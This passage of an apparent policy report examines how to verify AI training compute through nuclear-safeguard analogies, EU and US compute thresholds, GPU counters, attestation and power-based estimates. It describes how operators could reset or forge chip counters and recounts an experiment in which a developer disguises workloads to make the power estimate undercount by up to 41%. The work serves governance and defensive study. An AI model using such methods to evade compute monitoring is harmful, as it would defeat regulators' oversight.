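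Turning the signals into a count can be difficult. Some CANDU reactors use a fuel-handling method that makes the core discharge signal hard to interpret, so the IAEA could not efficiently match it with the bundle counter. Alessandrello, Mingrone and Bertl (2021), in *Core Discharge Monitor Machine Learning Algorithm For Candus With Fuel Separator Method*, trained several machine-learning models to recognize the bundles. They chose a decision tree, partly because people can follow how it produces a result, which matters when that result might lead to an accusation against a state.

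The IAEA can also check some research reactors without counting fuel, by measuring the temperature and flow of the cooling water and calculating the total energy produced. From this it can judge whether the reactor could have made a substantial amount of weapons material. A data center turns nearly all its electricity into heat, so a similar measurement could give a rough upper limit on how much computing took place there.

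### Seals that people can defeat

The IAEA's traditional seal dates from the 1960s. It is a copper and brass cap on a loop of wire, with unique markings inside. The inspector cuts the wire and sends the seal to headquarters in Vienna, where staff check the markings.

Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2005) reported in *Nuclear safeguards and security* that their team at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, had defeated all of the hundreds of seals it studied, including at least 20 in nuclear use. Electronic seals often did worse than cheap mechanical ones.

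These results show that no inspectorate should treat an intact seal as proof. They don't show that a state could break every seal unnoticed, because tampering is harder at a site with cameras than on a laboratory bench. Where material is hard to reach, the IAEA often uses two devices that work on different principles, such as a seal and a camera, so that no single failure or method of tampering disables both.

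Johnston and colleagues also criticized inspectorates for treating a state as if it were a thief, who has to enter a building that belongs to someone else. A state that breaks a treaty already owns the building, has a country's resources, and knows that the inspectors are away most of the time. Its staff may even attach the seals while the inspector watches. An essay published by the Acronym Institute criticized the IAEA for taking two of its seals from American domestic security with very minor changes.

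An ordinary seal has to preserve evidence of tampering until an inspector arrives, which gives the holder time to hide it. The Los Alamos team proposed a seal that holds a secret known only to the inspectorate and erases it when someone opens the seal. If the secret is missing or wrong, the inspector knows about the tampering. An accelerator could similarly erase the cryptographic key it uses for attestation when someone opens the chip, so that it could no longer sign its readings.

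They also distinguish inventory, which means counting and locating things, from security, which assumes that somebody is trying to deceive you. They warn that organizations often introduce a device for inventory and gradually come to rely on it for security. The H100's built-in counters were meant for debugging, and a regulator who adopted them unchanged would make the same mistake.

Newer seals address some of the weaknesses of older ones. The IAEA has introduced a coin-sized seal of aluminum and polycarbonate with patterns etched into its parts, which should let inspectors detect a copy or replacement. They check it on site with a handheld reader instead of sending it to Vienna. This saves a lot of work, since the IAEA verified 27,900 seals in 2021. By mid-2025, a new electronic seal was in use at eight facilities in four states, and laser systems that detect anyone entering a storage area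 were in use at five.

Seals and instruments also have to be reliable, because a fault can look like tampering. The IAEA reports availability above 99.9% for its cameras, electronic seals and unattended instruments, or fewer than one failure in 1,000 uses. Even if compute meters were as reliable, reading all 29,000 chips in the example once could produce up to 29 failures, each of which would need an explanation.

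### How many chips to inspect

An inspector does not have to examine all 29,000 chips. Suppose that a share *f* of them have altered meters and the inspector picks chips at random. Each pick has a chance of 1 − *f* of being an unaltered chip. The chance that all *n* picks are unaltered is (1 − *f*)^*n*, so the chance of finding at least one altered chip is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 10% of the meters are altered, 29 checks give a 95% chance of finding one:

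1 − 0.9^29 ≈ 0.95

If only 1% are altered, the inspector needs about 300 checks for the same chance. When the altered share *f* is small, the number of checks needed is roughly 3 divided by *f*. The size of the data center hardly matters as long as it has far more chips than the inspector checks, so 300 checks would work almost equally well for 29,000 chips or 290,000.

The inspector may need far fewer checks, because altering a few meters hides very little computation. Suppose a developer uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP and wants the meters to total less than the 10^25 threshold. Even if every altered meter showed zero, the developer would have to alter more than half of them, and five random checks would have about a 97% chance of finding one. If the run were only 5% over the threshold, altering about 5% of the meters could be enough, and the inspector would need about 62 checks for a 95% chance of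 finding one.

This arithmetic holds only if the inspector chooses chips at random. If the operator can guess or suggest which racks the inspector will visit, it can keep the altered chips elsewhere. The inspector should draw serial numbers at random from the full list and ask for those chips at short notice.

The inspector must also recognize tampering on sight. If an examination detects only half of the altered meters, 29 checks give a 77% chance of finding at least one, instead of 95%, and it takes 59 checks to reach 95%. If the examination cannot detect the method of tampering, more checks will not help.

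The examination can also flag untouched chips by mistake. If it does so 1% of the time, an honest operator who undergoes 300 checks has a 95% chance of at least one false alarm. A flagged chip, like a motion conflict in a tachograph, should therefore lead only to a closer examination.

Finally, the list must be complete. A chip that is not on it has no chance of being picked.

### Ansari's case for an IAEA standard

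Under the tamper-evident standard that Ansari recommends, a state could alter its own chips, but doing so would leave evidence. Inspectors could find that evidence by examining chips, cutting some open to compare their cross-sections with the design, or noticing inconsistencies in a register of chips.

Other parts of the nuclear system have counterparts in this proposal. The register would track each chip from the factory to its destruction, as material accounts track uranium. Power monitoring would correspond to environmental sampling, in which inspectors collect traces that can reveal undeclared nuclear work. Controls on chipmaking machines would resemble limits on enrichment technology. Ansari thinks the on-chip meter still needs research.

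The sampling formula supports such a standard when a state has to tamper with chips one at a time. To hide half its training compute, the state would have to alter thousands of chips, and inspectors would probably catch it by checking a handful. A specialist company might make the alterations cheaper, as Rebotix did with surgical instruments, but that would not make them harder to find.

The formula is much less reassuring if someone compromises an entire production run at the factory, because every chip in the sample would look the same and comparing them would not reveal the tampering. Inspectors would need a design they trust and a reliable way to compare a finished chip with it. Nuclear inspections offer little guidance on this, because inspectors don't have to check plutonium for hidden circuits.

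### Undeclared chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. A verifier has to confirm that a state has accurately described its declared uses of large-scale compute, and that it has no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centers. Meters and random checks help mainly with declared chips and known data centers.

The IAEA had the same difficulty in Iran, where it concluded that the government had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three locations. It could not determine whether the material was still outside its system. No seal or bundle counter could have prevented this, since the IAEA had none at places it did not know about.

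Hidden chips are probably harder to find than hidden nuclear material. As Ansari notes, chips are not radioactive, so radiation detectors at a border will not pick them up. A large data center uses a lot of power and gives off heat that infrared images can show, but a training run does not have to be conspicuous. Training BLOOM, an open language model, took about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP and about 3,600 kWh a day, an average of 150 kW. With the same type of chip and over the same period, a run of 10^25 FLOP would draw about 2.6 MW, and newer chips would need less. That is an ordinary load for a data center, and an infrared image cannot show what the computers inside are doing.

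The chips also do not need to be in one place. According to Ansari, startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. It is unclear whether this method can keep up with the largest models.

The most promising way to find undeclared chips is a register that starts at the factory, because fewer than two dozen plants made advanced chips in 2023. If the plants report every chip they ship, investigators can look for any that no data center declares. The register would miss chips sold before it began and any made in a country outside the treaty. For these, Baker and colleagues suggest whistleblower programs, national intelligence and interviews with staff. These methods need little new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about the undeclared chips and how loyal those people are.

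### Results that are easy to copy

Late detection does more damage with AI models than with nuclear material. If inspectors discover that 8 kg of plutonium is missing, the state still has only those 8 kg and needs time to make a weapon. A trained model is a set of files that the state can copy to other places, and shutting down the original data center will not remove the copies. Ansari mentions that the largest models take up terabytes, which may make unauthorized copying somewhat easier to notice, but this helps only if the owner wants to prevent copying.

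Inspectors also cannot recount the operations a chip performed last year, whereas they can weigh plutonium again if they doubt last year's account. If the chip's meter undercounted, they have to rely on other records, such as electricity bills or snapshots of the model that the developer saved during training. A compute meter therefore needs to be harder to alter than a nuclear seal, or inspectors need to check it more often.

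### Whether states would admit inspectors

The IAEA can inspect only where a state has agreed to inspections and continues to cooperate, as Iran again shows. In November 2025, five months after military attacks on Iranian nuclear sites, the IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities but still needed access to the damaged ones and to the enriched uranium. In January 2026 it warned Iran that it could not rule out diversion without declarations and access. According to the IAEA (2026), Iran replied that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections legally untenable.

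Tamper evidence does not force a state to admit inspectors, but a refusal is informative. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors can presume a violation when a state will not cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation, and that a treaty could make refusal itself a violation. Other states would then have to decide how to respond.

The nuclear precedent is weakest for the countries that matter most to AI. The United States and China are recognized nuclear-weapon states, which accept IAEA inspections only under voluntary agreements that cover selected facilities. According to the IAEA's glossary, analysts should consider that a state with such an agreement might withdraw material without notifying the agency. A chip treaty would require these governments to give more access to their data centers than they have given to their nuclear sites.

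Data center inspections would also raise worries about secrecy, since an inspector might learn about a company's models or a military project. One way to reduce this problem could be to follow the design of an enrichment monitor in the IAEA's handbook, which measures uranium gas continuously but gives the IAEA only a yes-or-no result. Twice a day it reports whether it is working, and it raises an alarm if it cannot confirm that the uranium is low-enriched. A compute meter could similarly report only whether a total had passed the threshold, although inspectors would still need to visit the chips to check the meters.

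Governments may find this easier to accept than a chip that a foreign authority can switch off. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist remote shutdown because it would give the producing countries, especially the United States, power over their infrastructure. The IAEA cannot shut down reactors, and it reports what it finds and leaves the response to governments.

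## Compute thresholds in European and American law

A compute threshold is harder to check than a limit on kilograms of plutonium, a unit everyone agrees on, because many of the operations used to develop a model do not count toward the threshold. To settle whether a model had passed it, a meter would have to show how many operations the chips performed, which model they were used for, which of them the law counts, and when the counted total passed the limit.

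### The present thresholds

Article 51 of the EU AI Act sets the lowest of the main thresholds. The act's extra duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning the large-scale risks that come with the most advanced capabilities. The act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total.

The developer can try to rebut this presumption, and the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. According to the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), to rebut the presumption a developer normally has to show that its model does not match the most advanced ones, and safeguards don't exempt a model.

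The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that the model will pass it. Companies reserve chips well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate total compute before the main training run begins. Most notifications should therefore arrive before a meter has recorded any compute. A meter would mainly help check developers who predicted a total below the threshold and did not notify.

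The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that it can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). Such requests can uncover a careless estimate, but the developer still supplies the evidence.

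California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, sets a threshold ten times as high as the EU's. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. The original also set its threshold at 10^26 operations, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*. The amended act presumably keeps that figure, since Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes it as closely following California's law. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

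| Law | Threshold | In force | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 floating-point operations | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | 3% of global turnover or €15 million |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations in the original act | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

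In both California and New York, the heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York originally defined this group by compute but switched to revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Revenue is much easier to verify than compute because companies already keep accounts that outside auditors check.

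The American penalties are small compared with the cost of training. Anthropic's chief executive said Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch AI estimates that its training used 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about a third of California's threshold. A $1 million fine would probably not deter a company with a strong reason to understate its compute.

The United States also had a federal threshold from October 2023, when President Biden issued an executive order requiring developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until January 2025, when President Trump revoked the order. The order also covered computing clusters that could perform 10^20 operations per second. Running at full speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in under 12 days. An inspector can check a cluster's capacity by counting its chips, without a record of how the owner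 used them.

### How many models exceed the thresholds

No reliable public count of models above these thresholds exists for late 2026. Epoch AI's list, which stops in mid-2025, contains 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP and mentions another 22 that might be. Only two of the 33, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10^26 FLOP.

Even this list is uncertain, since Epoch AI labels only nine of the 33 estimates "high-precision". It inferred several of the others from how well the models performed on standard tests. When Epoch AI tried this method on models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model, above the European threshold at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, although the true figure of 7.9 × 10^24 was below it.

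More models have surely passed both thresholds since then, but developers publish very little about them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists training compute among the topics on which companies disclose least. *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, December 2026) found no published training compute figure for any model in a timeline of leading models, and almost no outside estimates for models from the past year. Ritchie points out that the companies know the numbers and could publish them immediately.

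Forecasts give a rough idea of how many models will exceed compute thresholds. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

This growth has led some governments to call for a higher European threshold. Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025) that France and Germany wanted to spare local companies the extra duties. The Commission can change the figure without a new law, and it listed a review among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers'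 outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission had not committed to a change by April. As of early December, the threshold still appears to be 10^25.

The Commission might eventually choose a threshold that rises with the largest training runs. In Epoch AI's median projection, 235 notable models exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2030, but only 11 of that year's models use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. A meter that reported only whether a total had passed a limit, as the previous section suggested to preserve secrecy, would then need a secure way to update that limit.

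### What developers must count

The European total is cumulative. The Commission generally wants developers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller and more specialized dataset. It treats all the developer's later work on a model as part of the same model's lifecycle. A model could therefore start below the threshold and pass it after release, so regulators could not rely on a meter reading from release day alone.

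Developers must also count the compute they use to generate synthetic data, meaning training examples written by a model, unless the data is publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 examples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100.

Failed experiments do not count if the developer discards the results and only learns from them. An abandoned training run is probably exempt for the same reason, but its compute would count if the developer later used its parameters as the starting point for a new model. The meter records the run before anyone can know whether the parameters will be reused, so somebody has to keep the record until the developer decides.

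Developers may also leave out:

- tests of the finished model, including attempts to provoke harmful behavior
- training of auxiliary models, such as one that scores the main model's answers during training
- training of a "parent" model whose outputs teach the new one
- repeated calculations that save memory

California's shorter definition includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers) or other material modification. It does not mention synthetic data, so a developer might reasonably calculate a lower total for California than for the EU.

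According to the law firm Freshfields, the European Commission treats a company that modifies another developer's model as the developer of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. The largest Llama 3.1 model was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, a third of which is about 1.3 × 10^25. A company could therefore use more than 10^25 FLOP to modify it without being treated as the developer of a new model under this rule. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the limit for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. To apply the rule, a regulator would need to know which model the company started from and how much compute it added.

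The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the act differently. The Commission also says its list of exemptions may change. Building these exemptions into a chip that may stay in use for years would therefore be unwise. The chip could instead record every operation, and the regulator could apply the current rules afterward.

### Operations performed and operations counted

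The exemption for repeated calculations can create a large gap between a meter reading and a correct declaration. Of the roughly six FLOP per parameter that training takes for each token, two go into processing the token. If the chip repeats this whole step to save memory, it performs two extra FLOP:

(2 + 4 + 2) ÷ (2 + 4) ≈ 1.33

A correct declaration of 10^25 FLOP would then correspond to about 1.33 × 10^25 FLOP on the chips. The gap is smaller if the chips repeat only part of the step.

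The other exemptions widen the gap. The figures in this example are invented, in units of 10^24 FLOP:

| Activity | Performed on the chips | Counted in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Repeated calculations in that run | 2.3 | 0 |
| Generating private synthetic data | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Training a model that scores answers | 0.2 | 0 |
| Tests of the finished model | 0.5 | 0 |
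| Failed experiments | 2.0 | 0 |
| Total | 14.0 | 9.0 |

The chips performed 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, but the developer correctly declares 9 × 10^24 and remains below the threshold. A regulator who compared the raw reading with the threshold would wrongly accuse this developer of exceeding it. But if the regulator accepted every deduction without evidence, a dishonest developer could relabel part of the main run as failed experiments. The regulator would then know only an upper limit from the meter and would depend on the developer's labels for everything else, as with the driver who records unloading as rest. Checking the labels is a separate problem from counting, because it requires a record of what each job did and which model it produced.

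If all the chips a developer could have used together performed less than 10^25 FLOP, no model trained only on those chips can have passed the threshold, even if the labels are wrong. This check would spare small developers a detailed investigation, but it would rarely help a large company, whose chips pass that total in ordinary work.

The 30% error margin matters most near the threshold. It applies to the reported figure, so a developer who declares 9 × 10^24 FLOP could have used up to 1.17 × 10^25. Any declaration between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 leaves doubt about which side of the threshold the model is on. The margin allows for honest uncertainty. A developer may not subtract 30% from a figure it knows, and it must document its method and assumptions.

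One of the Commission's own examples shows how an assumption about utilization can use up this margin. The model took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s, and the Commission assumes 50% utilization to estimate 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At 38%, the lower end of what Meta reported for Llama 3.1, the estimate would be about 5 × 10^23, or 23% less. A counter that recorded operations directly would remove the need to assume a utilization rate, though its accuracy on existing chips would have to be measured.

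California also counts operations on integers, or whole numbers, so a meter that recorded only floating-point operations could miss work that counts there. Keeping a separate total for each number format would work for both laws, and the totals would still be useful if a legislature later decided that a 4-bit operation should count for less than a 16-bit one.

### The objection to compute as a measure

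Even a perfect count of training compute may be a poor guide to what a model can do, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same number of operations. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B achieves results comparable to Grok 4's on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, thanks to better selection of its training data. Training compute also depends on the number of training tokens, so the ratio of the two models' training FLOP may be smaller or larger than 90.

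Grok 4's training run is the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI. Yet Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that evaluators did not find the model markedly better than smaller ones such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. One suspected reason is that Grok 4 lacked algorithmic improvements that other companies had made.

Distillation, in which a new model learns from a stronger one, is a more serious problem because the exemption for parent models applies to it. Suppose a developer trains a parent with 10^26 FLOP, then uses it to train a smaller model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The smaller model may gain much of the parent's ability, but its declared total is only 2 × 10^24 FLOP, plus the compute the parent used to generate any private training data. If the developer never releases the parent, the only model the public uses may be well below the threshold.

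Many recent models also perform better if they do more computation while answering a question. For this reason, Epoch AI declined to estimate the training compute of OpenAI's o1 from its test results. A training threshold does not cover the computation later used for each answer. A meter could count it too, but current laws set no limit on it.

Defenders of the threshold see it as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look. The objections above would be decisive if it were meant to measure danger. The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" and gives practical reasons for using it. Training compute combines model size and the amount of training data in one number, and developers can estimate it fairly easily, even before training begins, when there is no model to test.

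The defense of compute thresholds as a filter works reasonably well in the EU, because other procedures can correct the filter's mistakes. A developer can contest the classification of a large but weak model, and the Commission can designate a small but powerful one. The defense is weaker in California, where a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations falls outside the definition of a frontier model, however capable it is.

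An expensive meter is not worth its cost if a compute threshold used as a filter selects the wrong models. Better algorithms and distillation mostly cause the threshold to miss capable models, and measuring compute more accurately will not find them. The case for metering is therefore strongest for rules that depend on the amount of training itself, such as a treaty limiting the size of training runs. For the AI Act, testing models directly may be a better use of the money.

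### What the law asks of chips

The European and state laws regulate developers and do not require chips to record anything. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would regulate the chips themselves, but it covers their location and not what they compute. It is meant to stop smugglers from taking advanced AI chips to China.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026, ten months after the bill was introduced. The text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) would give the Commerce Department one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that companies export or transfer abroad. The mechanism must help verify that nobody has illegally diverted the chip, but it need not be part of the chip. Periodic audits at the buyer's site and a signal that reveals the chip's location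 would both qualify, and the department would decide which to require.

The bill would also require companies to report when a mechanism could not confirm that a chip was still in a permitted place, including when they found signs of tampering. They would first get a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. A compute meter would need a similar reporting rule.

Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the audits are only "periodic" and argues that they should be random or at very short notice, like checks for altered meters. Rehman also criticizes the deadlines, because the department could take two years to assess stronger mechanisms and another two to require them, or choose not to require them at all.

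In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review in an interview on November 12 that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the technical proposals with "yeah, of course we can do this".

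Foster's account is plausible but weak evidence, because Foster supports the bill, Nvidia put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia has announced a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and could indicate which country the chips are in. But a voluntary tool does not have to resist customers' attempts to fake their chips' location, so Nvidia could offer one and still doubt that tracking would stop smugglers. Even if location tracking is feasible, a secure count of operations may not be, because a meter has to record a chip's work continuously, while an occasional signal is enough to reveal its approximate location.

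In mid-November 2026, Congress was considering the Chip Security Act as part of the annual defense bill, whose final text was due in December. The act does not appear to have become law by early December.

Even if the bill passes, it would not cover chips that stay in the United States, which has more AI data centers than any other country. Its most useful provision for metering may be an optional one that lets the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip. This would give inspectors part of the complete list of chips they need before they can add up readings or choose a random sample.

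Foster also plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require a license to operate advanced GPUs. A chip could not connect until someone had verified the license. This would be closer to the lock-out on a surgical instrument than to an odometer, although the license would control whether a chip may be used, not necessarily how much.

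## Counters and outside measurements on today's accelerators

Accelerators already on sale record some of their own work, although no AI law requires it. According to a RAND report that Ansari cites, the H100 has performance counters for floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, power, and the data it exchanges with other GPUs and the rest of the server. A regulator who wanted a compute meter soon could start with these counters or with measurements taken from outside the chip.

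### What the counters record

Engineers use performance counters to find out why a program runs slowly. If a GPU spends most of its time waiting for data, an engineer can see this in the memory counters and reorganize the program. Engineers doing this work need to reset the counters freely and have no reason to falsify them.

A regulator needs a total that the operator cannot reset. But a GPU sits in a server, called the host, whose software starts the GPU's jobs and reads its counters. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) warns that anyone with full control of the host can reset, forge or suppress the readings. It also notes that even the H100 has no sealed log. Lowering a car's odometer reading requires tampering, but a data-center operator may reset a GPU's counters during ordinary maintenance, so a low reading would not be evidence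 of tampering.

Cloud companies divide single GPUs among several customers. This hides some low-level readings and makes it harder to tell how much compute each customer used.

Even accurate readings are easy to misinterpret. Nvidia's standard monitoring tool reports utilization as the share of time the GPU was busy, whereas the European Commission's formula uses the share of its peak rate that the chip achieved. A GPU can be busy 80% of the time and still perform only 40% of the operations it could have performed in that period. A regulator who entered 80% in the formula would get twice the true figure.

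The readings are still informative when the operator is honest. Ansari describes software that recognized AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, using power, network traffic and the activity of the accelerator's cores and memory. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) reached 98.2% with readings taken once a second. Such methods could help supply the labels that a plain count of operations lacks. However, Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested whether the 95% figure holds when operators disguise their work.

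### What Nvidia's attestation covers

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service combines attestation with readings of power, temperature, utilization, memory bandwidth and errors. It became generally available in May 2026, according to Converge Digest (2026), and is free for owners, operators and cloud tenants of Nvidia's data-center GPUs. A small program on the host collects the readings and sends them to Nvidia's cloud service. Nvidia has published the program's code so that customers can check what it collects.

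For attestation, the same program obtains measurements of the GPU's firmware and configuration, signed with a certificate stored on the chip. A separate Nvidia service compares these measurements with reference values that Nvidia generated when it built the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. Fleet Intelligence runs the check daily or whenever the customer requests it. Intel describes the same comparison in its own attestation service and calls the reference values "golden measurements".

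Passing the integrity check is good evidence that the GPU is genuine and has approved, unmodified firmware. It does not show how much work the GPU has done, just as a certificate that a car has its original odometer would not state the mileage. NVIDIA collects usage data separately and repeatedly through its GPU management software, and displays it on a different tab. The company describes signatures only for the integrity evidence, so an operator could probably pass every check and still report false utilization.

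Attestation also covers fewer chip generations than monitoring does. Fleet Intelligence can monitor Hopper, the H100's generation, but it attests only the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

Accelerators can also run a job in a protected mode that isolates it from the host, but researchers have repeatedly broken protections of this kind.

A firmware change might close part of the gap. If firmware covered by attestation read the operation counter and signed the total before passing it to the host, the host could withhold the reading but could not alter it unnoticed, and the regulator would see that a reading was missing. Nvidia does not appear to offer this. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, report on a workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. They think some mechanisms for verifying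 AI work may need only new firmware or drivers, but regard protection against well-resourced attackers as an open problem.

NVIDIA originally presented Fleet Intelligence as an opt-in service that customers would install themselves. On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require the service for neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. These companies will use it to verify the identity and location of their GPUs in audits by the US Commerce Department.

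A company that has diverted chips to a forbidden country would have a reason to falsify the data, unlike a customer who installs the tool to prevent breakdowns. The service currently covers over 100,000 GPUs, about the number O'Gara and colleagues give as an example of what one leading developer uses for training.

### How close a built-in meter is

Ansari rates governance mechanisms on a four-step scale: currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D, and speculative. On-chip compute metering is rated "requires R&D", which means it is technically plausible but has no working prototype.

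Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If work began in January 2027, meters would become widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Better design tools might shorten development, but the rollout depends on how quickly operators replace their old chips.

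Ansari compares three designs. The cheapest adapts the existing counters and adds logic that compares their total with a licensed maximum. It is also the weakest against a dishonest operator, because the existing counters are unprotected.

A second design spreads thousands of small security circuits across the chip. An attacker would have to deal with many of them, but each is exposed because no single protective shell surrounds them all.

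The third, called FlexHEG, puts a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure, where it monitors everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. One enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of circuits, but the whole meter fails if that enclosure does. Nobody has published how much this arrangement would slow the chip down.

Ansari suggests adapted counters for domestic regulation, where cloud companies cooperate, and the enclosed processor for international agreements. The counters fit the AI Act fairly well. A developer who wants to stay below the Act's threshold can now choose a convenient estimate of utilization and defend it as an honest judgment. With a recorded count, the developer would have to forge data, which is much harder to explain as a mistake. A treaty partner could not rely on the same counters, because the state being checked may control every host.

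### Estimating computation from power

A verifier who doesn't trust the counters needs a second measurement, just as a smart tachograph checks its gearbox sensor against satellite positions. Power is an obvious candidate because every operation uses energy.

In 2026, a researcher supported by the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory tested how well the amount of computation can be estimated from power use. The researcher used two linked Nvidia V100s, a GPU several generations old that developers once used to train leading models. The estimating software had access to the GPUs' power use, their memory activity and the traffic between them, but not to the code they were running.

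The researcher wrote a program that imitates training a language model on random tokens, and ran it with 91 combinations of settings such as the model's size and the length of its texts. The researcher dropped three combinations that kept the GPUs busy less than 80% of the time, because that would be unrealistic for a large developer, and ran each of the other 88 ten times.

A standard software tool calculated the true amount of computation from the matrix sizes. Multiplying an *m* × *k* matrix by a *k* × *n* matrix takes about 2 × *m* × *k* × *n* FLOP, and the tool added up these counts during the run.

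The basic method subtracts the energy that went into other things and divides the rest by the energy cost of computation:

F = (E − a × M − b × L − p × t) ÷ e

Here F is the computation in trillions of FLOP, and E is the energy the GPUs used above their idle use. M is the data moved to and from memory and L is the data moved between the two GPUs, both in terabytes, while *a* and *b* are the energy used per terabyte of each. *p* is a fixed overhead power, *t* is the length of the run, and *e* is the energy used per trillion FLOP.

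The researcher fitted the constants on a random two-thirds of the 88 combinations, tested the formula on the remaining third, and repeated this with 200 random splits. The researcher then used a small neural network to replace or correct the formula.

| Method | Signals used | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | Power, memory activity, link traffic | 15.1% |
| Formula | Power and memory activity | 15.1% |
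| Formula | Power only | 12.9% |
| Small neural network | All three, and the length of the run | 10.4% |

Removing the memory and link signals made the formula more accurate, possibly because the memory signal records how often the memory was active, which only roughly indicates how much data moved. Not needing these signals is convenient for a verifier, since a power meter is much easier to install than a tap on the links between GPUs.

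A median error of 10.4% is well within the 30% that the European Commission allows for a developer's own estimate. But with all three signals in the formula, many of the combinations were off by more than 20%.

These errors would probably not cancel out in a large data center, because they seem to depend heavily on the type of work, and in a training run thousands of chips do much the same work. If the method reads 20% too low on one chip because of the model's design, it will tend to read too low on the others.

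### When the developer tries to mislead the estimate

The researcher then played a developer trying to hide computation. The rules allowed full control of the GPUs but no interference with the readings, and they limited a misleading workload to twice the GPU time of an ordinary one.

Most of the strategies had little effect on the error. The most effective one raised the median error to about 25%, and the worst single estimate was 41% too low. The neural network was the most accurate method on ordinary workloads but the easiest to mislead, so a regulator should not choose a method only by its accuracy with honest developers.

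At a 41% undercount, a run 70% above the European threshold would appear to be right at it:

1.7 × 10^25 × (1 − 0.41) ≈ 10^25

The regulator would have to investigate every reading above 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP to be sure of catching every run above 10^25 FLOP. Many of those readings would come from honest developers whose runs were well below the threshold.

In another test, the monitoring software reported one training run as four separate jobs. A running total for each GPU would be less vulnerable to this error, because it does not depend on where one job ends and the next begins.

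The 41% figure may overstate the danger, because the researcher did not test whether a real model would learn properly under the misleading conditions. It may also understate the danger, because the researcher worked alone with limited time, and a company's engineers might find a more effective attack. The same person both built the estimator and attacked it. A separate team might have done worse without that inside knowledge, or better because it had different ideas.

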